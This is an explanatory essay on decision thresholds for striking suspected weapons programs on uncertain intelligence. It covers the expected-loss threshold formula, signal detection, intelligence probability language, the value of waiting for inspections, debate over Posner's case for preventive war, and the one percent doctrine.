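# Decision thresholds for acting on weak evidence of weapons intent

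## Judging a threat and deciding to act on it

A government that suspects another state of secretly building a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon rarely gets proof either way. It gets satellite pictures of a building, customs records, an intercepted phone call, and perhaps a defector whose story may be false. It has to decide from that evidence whether to act, for instance by sabotage or an air strike. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-known case, and the same choice now comes up in proposals to deter or sabotage foreign AI projects.

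Whether to act depends on how likely it is that the state is building the weapon and how likely that would have to be to justify acting. The first is a question of fact for the intelligence analyst. The second is for the decision maker, because the answer depends on how bad it would be to attack an innocent state and how bad it would be to let a guilty one finish the weapon. The action threshold, written p*, answers the second question. It is the lowest probability of a real weapons program at which acting has a smaller expected loss than not acting.

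Separating the probability of a threat from the threshold for acting on it shows what people disagree about. Two ministers may both put the chance of a weapons program at 30 percent but disagree about bombing it, because one has a threshold of 10 percent and the other 60. More intelligence of the same quality will not settle that disagreement. Two others may put the chance at 65 and 90 percent and still agree on bombing, because both have a threshold of 50.

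In practice, people confuse judging a threat with deciding to act on it, often when they use the word "imminent". Jacobson (2026), in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?*, described a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, after the United States began attacking Iran on February 28. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies, whether those agencies had assessed an imminent nuclear threat from Iran. She answered that only the president could determine whether a threat is imminent. Stephen Marrin, who teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University, told Jacobson that judging how large and how imminent a threat is is squarely the agencies' job. Another specialist, Mark Chandler, said that the agencies never dictate policy and should not suggest it.

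Marrin and Chandler are both right, because calling a threat "imminent" involves two judgments. Analysts can estimate when Iran could have a weapon or launch an attack, but they cannot decide whether that date is close enough to justify force. In her answer, Gabbard left both judgments to the president.

Keeping the analyst out of the decision to act helps prevent the same fear from being counted twice. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, prohibits analysts from letting a preference for some policy influence their judgments. Suppose an analyst dreads missing a bomb and so raises an estimate from 30 percent to 50. The president, who dreads the same thing, has already lowered the threshold for acting because of it. The fear has now affected the decision twice, and nobody in the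 room can see that it has.

### Two ways to be wrong

The government acts or holds back, and the state has a program or has none. That makes four outcomes, two of them errors.

| | The state has a weapons program | The state has no weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| **The government acts** | Correct action | **False alarm:** acting against a state that has no weapons program |
| **The government holds back** | **Miss:** failing to act against a state that does have one | Correct restraint |

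Whether a case counts as a miss or a false alarm depends only on the facts, not on the quality of the decision. If a government holds back because it sees only a 5 percent chance of a real program, and the program turns out to exist, that is a miss even if holding back was sensible. A reckless attack that happens to hit a real program is not a false alarm.

Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Suppose the agencies suspect ten states of having a program, correctly put the chance at 30 percent for each, and three of the ten have one. A government with a threshold of 20 percent acts against all ten, which produces seven false alarms and no misses. With a threshold of 40 percent, it acts against none and misses three. To reduce both errors, it needs better evidence to tell the three from the seven. Psychologists formalize this in signal detection theory, which separately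 measures how well the evidence distinguishes two situations and how readily the judge says yes. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) applied the theory to intelligence analysis.

The example assumed that the agencies had the odds right, which there is some reason to doubt. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defense colleges that serve NATO members and their partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. They were also especially prone to false positives, believing things that were not true.

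If the same gap held for weapons intelligence, a president with a threshold of 80 percent who heard "90 percent" would attack on evidence that justified less than 60 percent confidence. It is far from certain that the gap would hold. Friedman's officials were answering surveys from intuition, and he does not present their answers as real-world judgments. Many more people work on finished intelligence. He also cites earlier studies with differing results. In one, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts were underconfident. In another, which is closest to the subject here, 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

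### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is about to happen. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that might arise later, such as a weapon not yet built. Politicians use "preemptive" for both, and in September 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked his staff whether there was a difference. The Pentagon's general counsel replied with *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Haynes, 2002), which quoted the department's dictionary. The dictionary defines a preemptive attack as one based on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent", and a preventive war as one started in "the belief" that a conflict is inevitable though not imminent, and that delay would be riskier.

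The two entries differ in the standard of proof as much as in timing, since "preemptive attack" requires indisputable evidence and "preventive war" requires only a belief. Haynes added that international law makes no such distinction and permits force before an armed attack only against an imminent threat. The Department of Defense removed "preemptive attack" from the dictionary in August 2011. It had already removed "preventive war" by April 2010 because, according to its own record, nobody could find a source document for the term.

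Preemptors and preventers also have different motives. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Levy describes preemptors as leaders who do not want war but feel they have no choice and want the advantage of striking first. Preventers want to fight while they are still stronger, on the reasoning "better now than later". Levy considers the clearest trigger for preventive action to be a rival about to cross the nuclear threshold, as when Israel struck an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

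Attacks on weapons programs are nearly always preventive, because a state cannot be about to use a weapon it has not finished building. By the time an attack with the weapon is imminent, a state trying to prevent it faces an existing arsenal, and it is too late to stop the program.

A preventer therefore has to be right about more things than a preemptor. A preemptor has to be right that an attack is coming, while a preventer has to be right that the program exists, that it would succeed if left alone, and that its owner would then use the weapon or extort something with it. If the first two steps each have a probability of 70 percent and the third 50 percent, the probability of the feared harm is about one in four. (A government compares only the first of these probabilities with p*. The other two reduce the expected harm from a miss, and so raise p*.) The attack also has to work. Levy points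 out that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to be worth the risk. Governments have often decided against preventive attacks. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting the bomb.

### Capability, intent and the decision to build

The phrase "has a weapons program" does not distinguish between capability, the ability to build a weapon, and weapons intent, a decision or settled aim to build one. Intent itself can range from wanting a bomb some day to having ordered one built.

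In spring 2025, US intelligence agencies believed that Iran had most of the capability to build a nuclear weapon but had not decided to build one. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they keep enriching the uranium. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to below 5 percent, while a weapon needs 90 percent. In early 2025 Iran was enriching to 60 percent, a level that experts told Fox News has no civilian use. Iran denied ever having sought nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and claimed a right to enrich for civilian purposes as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their annual threat assessment that spring, the US agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program it closed in 2003.

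Outsiders can quantify capability. Before the war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, US agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon. After the war they raised the estimate to a year, and *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reported that it was unchanged in May 2026. Such estimates are easy to misunderstand. They measure the time Iran would need once someone gave the order to build a weapon, not the likelihood that anyone will give it.

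An order to build a bomb may leave nothing to photograph, so analysts have to infer it from circumstantial signs. Most of these are ambiguous signals, which would appear whether or not a state was secretly arming. Enrichment to 60 percent fits a plan to build a bomb, but it also fits a wish to be able to build one later or to have something to trade away in negotiations. Al-Monitor reports that no other country has enriched to that level without eventually producing nuclear weapons. This favors the explanation that the state plans to build a bomb and deserves weight, though it comes from a handful of countries.

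Official wording can make a threat harder to judge. According to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026), Gabbard wrote in her Senate testimony of March 18 that Iran had made no effort since the 2025 strikes to rebuild its enrichment capability, but she did not repeat this when she spoke. The next day she told a House committee that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure and "maintained the intention to rebuild" its enrichment capability (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). Supporters and opponents of the war can each quote the statement that suits them. The written Senate statement concerns activity, which satellites can watch, while the House statement mainly concerns aims. Neither is a finding that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

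The law professor Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, warned against waiting for better evidence. In 1962 the United States could show the United Nations photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Waxman expected future cases to look more like the American presentation on Iraq some forty years later, which relied on circumstantial evidence that added up to likelihood but fell far short of certainty. He also pointed out that a state that intends to get a bomb may intend to use it, or may want it as a shield behind which to sponsor terrorism.

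### Probability and confidence

Since certainty is rare, analysts report in degrees. ICD 203 ties each permitted phrase to a range of percentages.

| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
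| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is weaker than it sounds. It leaves between 20 and 45 chances in a hundred that there is no program.

Probability is the chance that a statement is true, while confidence describes how sound a basis the analyst has for estimating that chance. Under ICD 203, confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. A pollster who has studied an election closely and somebody who has never heard of the candidates may both call it fifty-fifty, but the pollster's estimate warrants more confidence.

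The scale for confidence has much worse problems than the scale for probability. Most agencies use three levels (high, moderate and low), but ICD 203 does not define them. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, found that agencies disagreed on the criteria, that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and that senior readers were confused. The paper also dismissed as nonsensical a low-confidence judgment that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen.

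Someone can think a claim is very likely to be true and still have low confidence in that judgment. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who has run no tests but can be nearly certain that a new patient does not have some very rare disease, because hardly anyone has it. It also recounts a real case. In 2007, CIA Director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a suspected reactor in Syria was part of a weapons program, "of course it is", but he gave the judgment only low confidence because he could not find the program's other parts.

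Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single confidence scale with three separate questions: how much of the judgment comes from evidence about this case and how much from the analyst's prior beliefs, how widely reasonable analysts could differ, and how far the estimate might move if intelligence collection continued. They tested the idea by giving 223 national security professionals descriptions of decisions such as a hostage rescue, varying the stated probability and all three kinds of confidence. Each kind of confidence affected the answers differently.

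### "Likely, with low confidence"

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". Two episodes from 2025 show this confusion, one in each direction.

In January a CIA spokesperson said that the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely" than a natural one, and that both remained plausible. CBS News noted that the change was not based on new intelligence. The *Daily Mail* reported that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", a headline that Science Feedback judged a misrepresentation. The headline presented a judgment of likelihood as fact and omitted the confidence level.

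In June 2025, CNN reported on a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency of the damage American bombs had done to Iran's nuclear sites. The agency called the assessment preliminary and low-confidence, and said it would refine it. The White House's *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025) used the low confidence as a reason to dismiss the assessment. Some of its other reasons were fair: the intelligence came from one day after the strike, and the agency had not coordinated the report with other intelligence agencies. But the release also asserted "total obliteration" without qualification, even though low confidence in an estimate is not evidence for the opposite estimate.

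With a suspected weapons program, rounding the estimate up produces false alarms and rounding it down produces misses. A report of "likely, with low confidence" means that the best available estimate is between 55 and 80 percent but rests on thin evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that in standard decision theory, thin evidence does not change the choice between acting and not acting, so an estimate of 65 percent counts the same whether its basis is weak or strong. Many people find that hard to accept when the action would kill someone, and Friedman and Zeckhauser grant that weak evidence raises an ethical problem that the probability does not capture.

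Thin evidence clearly matters when officials must choose between acting now and waiting. In the fall of 2010, intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to collect more intelligence, but none of the new methods conclusively identified the people inside. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60 percent. By the spring of 2011, the officials had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and each further week raised the risk that the people in the compound would notice the surveillance or move. Obama ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed in those months, and that this change decided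 the matter.

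## How the costs of error set the threshold

Obama gained from waiting only while he was still learning something. The value of waiting is easier to see once we've worked out the threshold without it, so suppose for now that a government must act today or not at all. Its threshold then depends only on how much it would lose from each of the two errors.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that the state has a weapons program. F, for false alarm, is the extra loss from acting rather than holding back when there is no program, such as needless deaths. M, for miss, is the extra loss from holding back rather than acting when there is one. M is less than the whole harm of a hostile bomb, because the government would have lost something even if it had acted. A raid would kill people and cost money, and it might fail.

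Acting is a mistake only when there is no program, so its expected extra loss is (1 − p)F. Holding back is a mistake only when there is one, so its expected extra loss is pM. Acting is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F.

Multiplying out the right side gives pM > F − pF. Moving pF to the left gives p(F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives the action threshold:

p > F/(F + M) = p*.

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 10 and a miss causes a loss of 40, in any unit. The threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent. If the chance of a program is 30 percent, the expected extra loss is 7 from acting and 12 from holding back, so the government should act. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected extra loss is 9 from acting and 4 from holding back, so it should hold back.

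Doubling both losses leaves the threshold where it was, since only their ratio matters.

| How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm (M/F) | Action threshold (p*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

A very low threshold makes sense only if missing a real threat is much worse than acting on a false alarm. For a threshold of 1 percent, the figure in the "one percent doctrine" of 2001, a miss must be 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

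Other fields use the same rule. Doctors use it to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This equals F/(F + M) with H in place of F and B in place of M. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, the law professor John Kaplan proposed the rule for court verdicts in 1968, weighing the harm of acquitting the guilty against that of convicting the innocent. In nuclear strategy, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the cost of striking first with the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike.

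### When acting costs the same either way

The rule becomes simpler if the action costs the same amount, C, whether or not the program exists. Let L be the loss from a program that nobody stops, and s the chance that the action stops it. Holding back has an expected loss of pL. Acting costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − s)L from programs that survive. Acting is better when C < psL, so

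p* = C/(sL).

This is the earlier formula with F = C and M = sL − C.

Suppose a strike would do 20 units of harm and the weapons program, if it exists and is not stopped, would do 100. If the strike is certain to stop the program, the threshold for striking is a 20 percent probability that the program exists. If the strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, the threshold is 40 percent. If the chance is less than 20 percent, the threshold is above 100 percent, and the government should not strike even if it is certain that the program exists.

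A strike on a false alarm usually costs more than a justified one, because the attacker has to answer for having bombed an innocent state. If E is that additional cost, the threshold becomes (C + E)/(sL + E). With E at 20 and the strike sure to work, the threshold rises from 20 percent to 33 percent.

The chance that a program will fail, or that its owner will never use the weapon, belongs in L, not p. If a nuclear attack would do 1,000 units of harm and one program in ten leads to such an attack, L is 100. An official who sees a 30 percent chance that a program exists should compare that figure with the 20 percent threshold, and strike. An official who first cuts the 30 percent to 3, because most programs do not end in an attack, counts the same doubt twice and wrongly holds back. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about a related error. When a disease is defined by the event that treatment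 should prevent, such as a new blood clot, doctors can count the risk of that event both as the probability of disease and as the harm of leaving it untreated.

### A threshold for each response

Bombing is one of several possible responses. Each has its own cost and chance of success, and therefore its own threshold. The costs and chances below are invented, with L set at 100. A response succeeds if it stops the program directly or persuades the state to give it up.

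| Response | Cost (C) | Chance of success (s) | Threshold (p*) | Expected loss if p = 30% | Expected loss if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | – | 30 | 90 |
| Closer watching | 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 27.2 | 81.2 |
| Inspection | 1 | 25% | 4% | 23.5 | 68.5 |
| Sanctions | 3 | 30% | 10% | 24 | 66 |
| Sabotage | 6 | 40% | 15% | 24 | 60 |
| Air strike | 20 | 80% | 25% | 26 | 38 |
| Invasion | 57 | 95% | 60% | 58.5 | 61.5 |

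Passing the threshold means only that an action is better than doing nothing. At a probability of 30 percent, the air strike has passed its threshold but is still worse than inspection, sanctions or sabotage. At 90 percent, the air strike is the best choice. Invasion has also passed its threshold, but with these figures it is never the best choice, even if the program is certain to exist. Its cost is 37 higher than the air strike's, while its chance of success is only 15 percentage points higher, a gain worth at most 15.

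People who argue for a war often compare it with doing nothing, which makes the war look better than it is. In *Analysis of National Strategies to Counter a Country's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Caswell, Howard and Paté-Cornell (2011) compared strategies with one another, using a model to find the one whose cost and consequences would do the least harm. They applied the model to Iran.

### Why only better evidence reduces both errors

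Analysts could combine everything they know about a state into a single score. States with a weapons program would tend to score higher, but some states without one would also score high, and some with one would score low. CREATE (2022), a center at the University of Southern California that studies security risks, makes this point about algorithms that screen air passengers. The scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so somebody has to choose a cutoff.

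If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, signal detection theory defines the separation between the groups as d′ ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between their averages. In the table, the high cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations above the average score for innocent states, the low cutoff is half a standard deviation below it, and the middle cutoff is halfway between the two groups' averages.

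| Quality of the evidence (d′) | Cutoff | Share of real programs missed | Share of innocent states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | Middle | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | Low | 7% | 69% |
| 2 | Middle | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | Middle | 7% | 7% |

A government with the poorest-quality evidence must flag 69 percent of innocent states to miss only 7 percent of weapons programs. It can reduce both figures to 7 percent only by collecting much better evidence.

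An ROC curve plots the share of programs caught against the share of innocent states flagged, for every possible cutoff. Changing the cutoff moves a government along its curve, while better evidence puts it on a higher one. McClelland stresses that no point on a given curve is a better prediction than another, because the points differ only in how much weight each error is given. It is therefore unfair to call an intelligence agency incompetent for missing one program. The agency may have had good evidence and a high cutoff, and a lower cutoff would have produced more false alarms.

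Choosing the cutoff takes one more number. The threshold p* depends only on the costs of error, but the evidence needed to reach it also depends on how common weapons programs are. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply signal detection theory to scientific judgments, conclude that nobody can place such a cutoff without this base rate. If b is the share of suspected states that have a program, a piece of evidence justifies acting when

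(chance of seeing it if there is a program) / (chance of seeing it if there is none) > (F/M) × (1 − b)/b.

For an ambiguous signal the ratio on the left is close to 1, so the signal hardly changes the estimate, however alarming it looks.

McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-users. In a company of 1,000 employees where 2 percent use drugs, the test flags 19 users and 49 non-users, so an employee who tests positive has only a 28 percent chance of being a user. If weapons programs were as rare and evidence about them as accurate, an alarm would justify acting at a threshold of 20 percent but not at one of 50 percent. A second positive result would raise the probability to 88 percent if it were independent of the first, but two reports that trace back to the same defector are not independent.

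### What waiting is worth

Better evidence usually takes time. The earlier example had a strike that always works and causes a loss of 20, against a program that would cause a loss of 100, so the threshold is 20 percent. If p is 30 percent, striking now means a loss of 20 and never striking means an expected loss of 30. A government with only those two choices should therefore strike.

Now suppose that inspectors can settle the question, but there is a 10 percent chance that by the time they report, it will be too late to stop the program, perhaps because the state has finished the weapon or moved it.

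- If the inspectors report in time, the government strikes only if there is a program. The average cost is 0.3 × 20 = 6.
- If the window closes first, the government cannot strike and faces an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 8.4, less than half that of striking now. The reduction comes from the 70 percent of cases in which there is no target to strike.

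If q is the chance that the window closes first, waiting costs 6 + 24q. This stays below 20 until q reaches 14/24, or about 58 percent. So even if the government would more likely than not lose its chance to strike, it could still do better by waiting. In general, waiting is better as long as

q < C(1 − p) / (p(L − C)).

The limit on q falls quickly as the evidence gets stronger. Waiting is worth it only if q is below 17 percent when p is 60 percent, and below 3 percent when p is 90 percent.

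The same calculation gives a threshold for striking now instead of waiting for the inspectors: C/((1 − q)C + qL).

| Chance that the window closes first (q) | Threshold for striking now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

The costs of error are the same in every row, but a government with time should demand much stronger evidence than one with none.

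Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what can be learned by delaying an irreversible act when the future is uncertain. The OECD traces the concept to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974). It fits war well, because a government that holds back this month can usually attack next month, but it cannot take back an attack. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND monograph, similarly argues that the further off the enemy's attack is, the weaker the reason to strike now, because one can strike later if things do not improve.

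Governments have to estimate from intelligence how soon the window for action will close, and they can get it wrong. *Striking First* describes two cases in which leaders facing a long-term threat believed they had to strike at once or lose the chance: Israel before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States did not strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. German leaders' belief that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat was a powerful reason for going to war in 1914, but they had overestimated how fast the Russian economy was growing.

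Fear of losing the chance to attack can also lower the threshold too far. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* points out that a state cannot safely wait until its opponent has tested a bomb, since a failed attack might then bring nuclear retaliation. Waiting until just before the opponent has enough material for a bomb would require intelligence without any uncertainty. So the state attacks earlier to be safe, and this reasoning, taken far enough, can justify attacking even a peaceful program.

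Sometimes delay makes a strike more effective. When Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and its reactor at Arak were in early construction, the Washington Institute judged that bombing them would achieve little and that it made sense to wait until they were closer to completion. But it recommended destroying the workshops that made centrifuge parts as soon as possible, because those parts could supply a secret program.

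### Inspections that can be wrong

Real inspections are rarely conclusive. Suppose the inspectors are right 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is a program. If they report a program, the probability that one exists rises from 30 percent to 79 percent. If they report none, it falls to about 5 percent. The government strikes after a positive report and holds back after a negative one, accepting the small risk that the inspectors missed a program. The table gives the average cost of waiting for inspectors of different accuracy, with the other figures unchanged.

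| Accuracy of the inspection | Cost of waiting if q = 10% | Waiting beats striking now while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4 | 58% |
| 90% | 11.8 | 50% |
| 70% | 18.7 | 21% |
| 60% | 21.0 | never |

An inspection with 60 percent accuracy would provide some information, but not enough to change the decision. Even after a negative report, the probability would be 22 percent, above the 20 percent threshold, so the government would strike whatever the inspectors found. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if some possible result would change the decision. Before asking for more time, ministers could write down which finding would make them call off the attack. If they cannot think of one, they have no reason to wait.

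The suspected state may also refuse to let inspectors in, and refusal is an ambiguous signal. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) presents a model in which some governments with nothing to hide would rather suffer an attack than open their facilities, because giving in would damage their standing too much at home or abroad. The paper gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who let UN inspectors into Iraq but did not fully cooperate, in order to suggest that he might have forbidden weapons. An attacker that waits for clearer evidence may therefore not get it.

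### Posner's case for preventive war

In December 2004, after the United States had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the federal appeals judge and law professor Richard Posner published a numerical argument of this kind in *Preventive War*, a post on the blog he wrote with the economist Gary Becker. Posner (2004) argued that a threat need not be imminent before a state may go to war, and that a rational decision compares costs and benefits "to the nation".

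*Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (Healy, 2004) reprinted Posner's calculation about preventive war to mock it. In it, an adversary has a 50 percent chance of attacking in the future. The attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. Spending 15 on extra defenses would reduce the expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike today would cost 5 and eliminate the risk of attack. Since 5 is less than 35, the calculation favors the strike. Posner's historical example was the German reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936.

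The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on assuming that a preventive war costs little and is certain to work. With a cost of 5, a loss of 100 and certain success, the threshold is 5 percent, a tenth of the 50 percent probability of attack that Posner assumes. If the war instead cost 25 and had an even chance of succeeding, its total expected cost would be 50, including the attacks it failed to prevent, and the victim would do better to spend 15 on defenses.

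Posner also left out the option of waiting. Even with his own figures, waiting for conclusive evidence would cost less than striking at once, as long as the chance of losing the opportunity to strike stayed below about 8 percent. That margin is small because his figures put the cost of war so low. A commenter on Healy's post, "dsquared", made the general point that whoever starts a war gives up the chance to start it later on better terms, and should count this loss as part of the cost.

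The Rhineland example does little to support Posner's argument. *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), another reply from that week, disputes that invading Germany would have been right, even judged with hindsight, and denies that what people knew about Hitler in 1936 could have justified it. It adds that many feared dangers have passed peacefully, and that many attacks planned as quick victories have turned into long wars. If that is the usual pattern, Posner's figure for the chance of attack is too high and his figure for the cost of war is far too low.

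Becker wrote that more destructive weapons had considerably reduced the degree of certainty that preventive action requires. This follows from the formula if only L grows. But C is also higher when the state being attacked may already have such weapons, and if C grows as fast as L, the threshold stays the same.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

Posner granted that it is hard to estimate how likely a future attack is or how bad it would be. The blog post *Posner and Becker on Preventive War* (2004) argued that this makes his formula useless. Its example assumes a 50 percent chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 100, and a war that would cause a loss of 25. The formula favors war, because the expected loss from waiting is 50. But if each figure could be wrong by up to 30 percent, the expected loss could be as low as 24.5 from waiting and 32.5 from war, which favors waiting, or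 as high as 84.5 from waiting and only 17.5 from war, which favors war.

Those extremes are less troubling than they look. Waiting is better only if the attack is both less likely and less harmful than estimated, and in nearly all of those cases the war must also cost more than estimated. If the three errors are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, war still costs less in about 99 percent of the combinations. But in government the errors are often not independent, because officials who want a war are tempted to overstate the threat and understate the cost of fighting it. Dsquared also complained that the inputs are so subjective that people can bend them to rationalize a war they have already decided on.

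A government can use the threshold without knowing p exactly, because it only needs to know whether p is above or below p*. If the analysts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, more evidence could change the decision, and the government can ask whether it has time to collect it. A government that refuses to estimate p and holds back is still treating p as lower than p*. The blogger who called the formula worthless admitted in the comments that making officials assign and defend such numbers would have enormous value.

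In *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, Ben-Haim argues that when one option looks better but is far more uncertain than another, a planner may reasonably pick the one that looks slightly worse. This rule does not always favor peace, because the results of holding back can be as uncertain as those of a war.

In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2004), argued for a general rule against preventive war instead of a calculation for each case, because governments know too little and tend to overestimate their own capabilities. He conceded that ignorance also affects the decision not to fight, but still thought the case for caution was strong. The formula shows how much the second reason can matter. Suppose officials believe that a strike would cost 20 and succeed nine times in ten, when it would really cost 40 and succeed six times in ten.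 With L at 100, they will use a threshold of 22 percent when the right one is 67 percent. A government that knows its officials make mistakes of this size, but cannot tell when, may lose less by following a fixed rule than by trusting each new calculation, even though the rule would make it miss some real threats.

### If the losses have no common measure

The formula requires only the ratio of the harm from a miss, where a real weapon goes unstopped, to the harm from a false alarm, where a strike was needless. Any government that has a threshold has already chosen this ratio, though many people think it is impossible or indecent to weigh the deaths of factory workers against the chance of a hostile bomb. A president who would strike at a probability of 20 percent but no lower treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. His ministers can ask him whether he would accept four needless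 strikes to avoid one miss.

Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their thresholds, or are unaware of it. It is also often unclear whether the people affected would agree with the ratio. Stating it at least lets others object.

The formula can also give different weights to different kinds of loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it compared with the harm of the disease. A government that thinks harm it inflicts is twice as bad as equal harm it suffers would multiply C by two, which raises a threshold of 20 percent to 40 percent. Some people would object to any such weight because they believe certain acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong regardless of the numbers.

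### If the government counts only its own losses

Posner's phrase "to the nation" drew sharp criticism. Anderson (2004), in *Clauswitz and the ghost in the machine of war*, asked whether preventive war is about the consequences for everyone or only for one's own side. The philosopher Chris Bertram, commenting on Healy's post, called Posner's version a recipe for aggressive war and said it would justify a nation of fanatics who cared little about their own survival in starting a nuclear war. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, passed on another worry, that the adversary may be making the same calculation and may attack first to forestall the attack it expects.

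These objections concern which harms Posner included in the formula, and a government can include others. Suppose a strike costs the attacker 20 and is sure to prevent a loss of 100. The attacker's threshold is 20 percent if it counts only its own losses. If the strike also does harm worth 30 to people in the target country and the attacker counts that harm equally, the cost rises to 50 and the threshold to 50 percent. If the attacker also counts harm worth 50 that the weapon would have done to neighboring countries, the prevented loss, L, rises to 150 and the threshold falls to 33 percent. Two governments with the same intelligence may set thresholds of 20 and 50 percent only because they disagree about whether to count harm to people in the target country.

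## The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, two months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, CIA Director George Tenet and other officials told Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in his book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In his account, Cheney said that if there was even a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get the bomb, the government must "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

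Suskind was not at the meeting, and his book came out more than four years later. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a July 2006 comment on the book, recommended it to readers who wanted the story from the point of view of Tenet and other senior CIA managers, who were then in a bitter fight with the White House over blame. The exact wording of Cheney's remark therefore warrants some caution. There is more reason for caution about the word "doctrine", because the quoted remark concerned a single threat. Suskind turned it into a rule for all threats and wrote that it shaped American policy for years.

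### What the scientists had done

The two men were Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, who had retired from Pakistan's nuclear program and founded a charity that worked in Afghanistan. Mahmood had worked on the secret centrifuge program and designed a reactor that could make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year, and Majeed was an expert on nuclear fuel (Albright and Higgins 2002, *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*). Mahmood openly supported the Taliban and called Pakistan's nuclear capability the property of all Muslims. He also believed that djinns, spirits made of fire, could solve the energy crisis.

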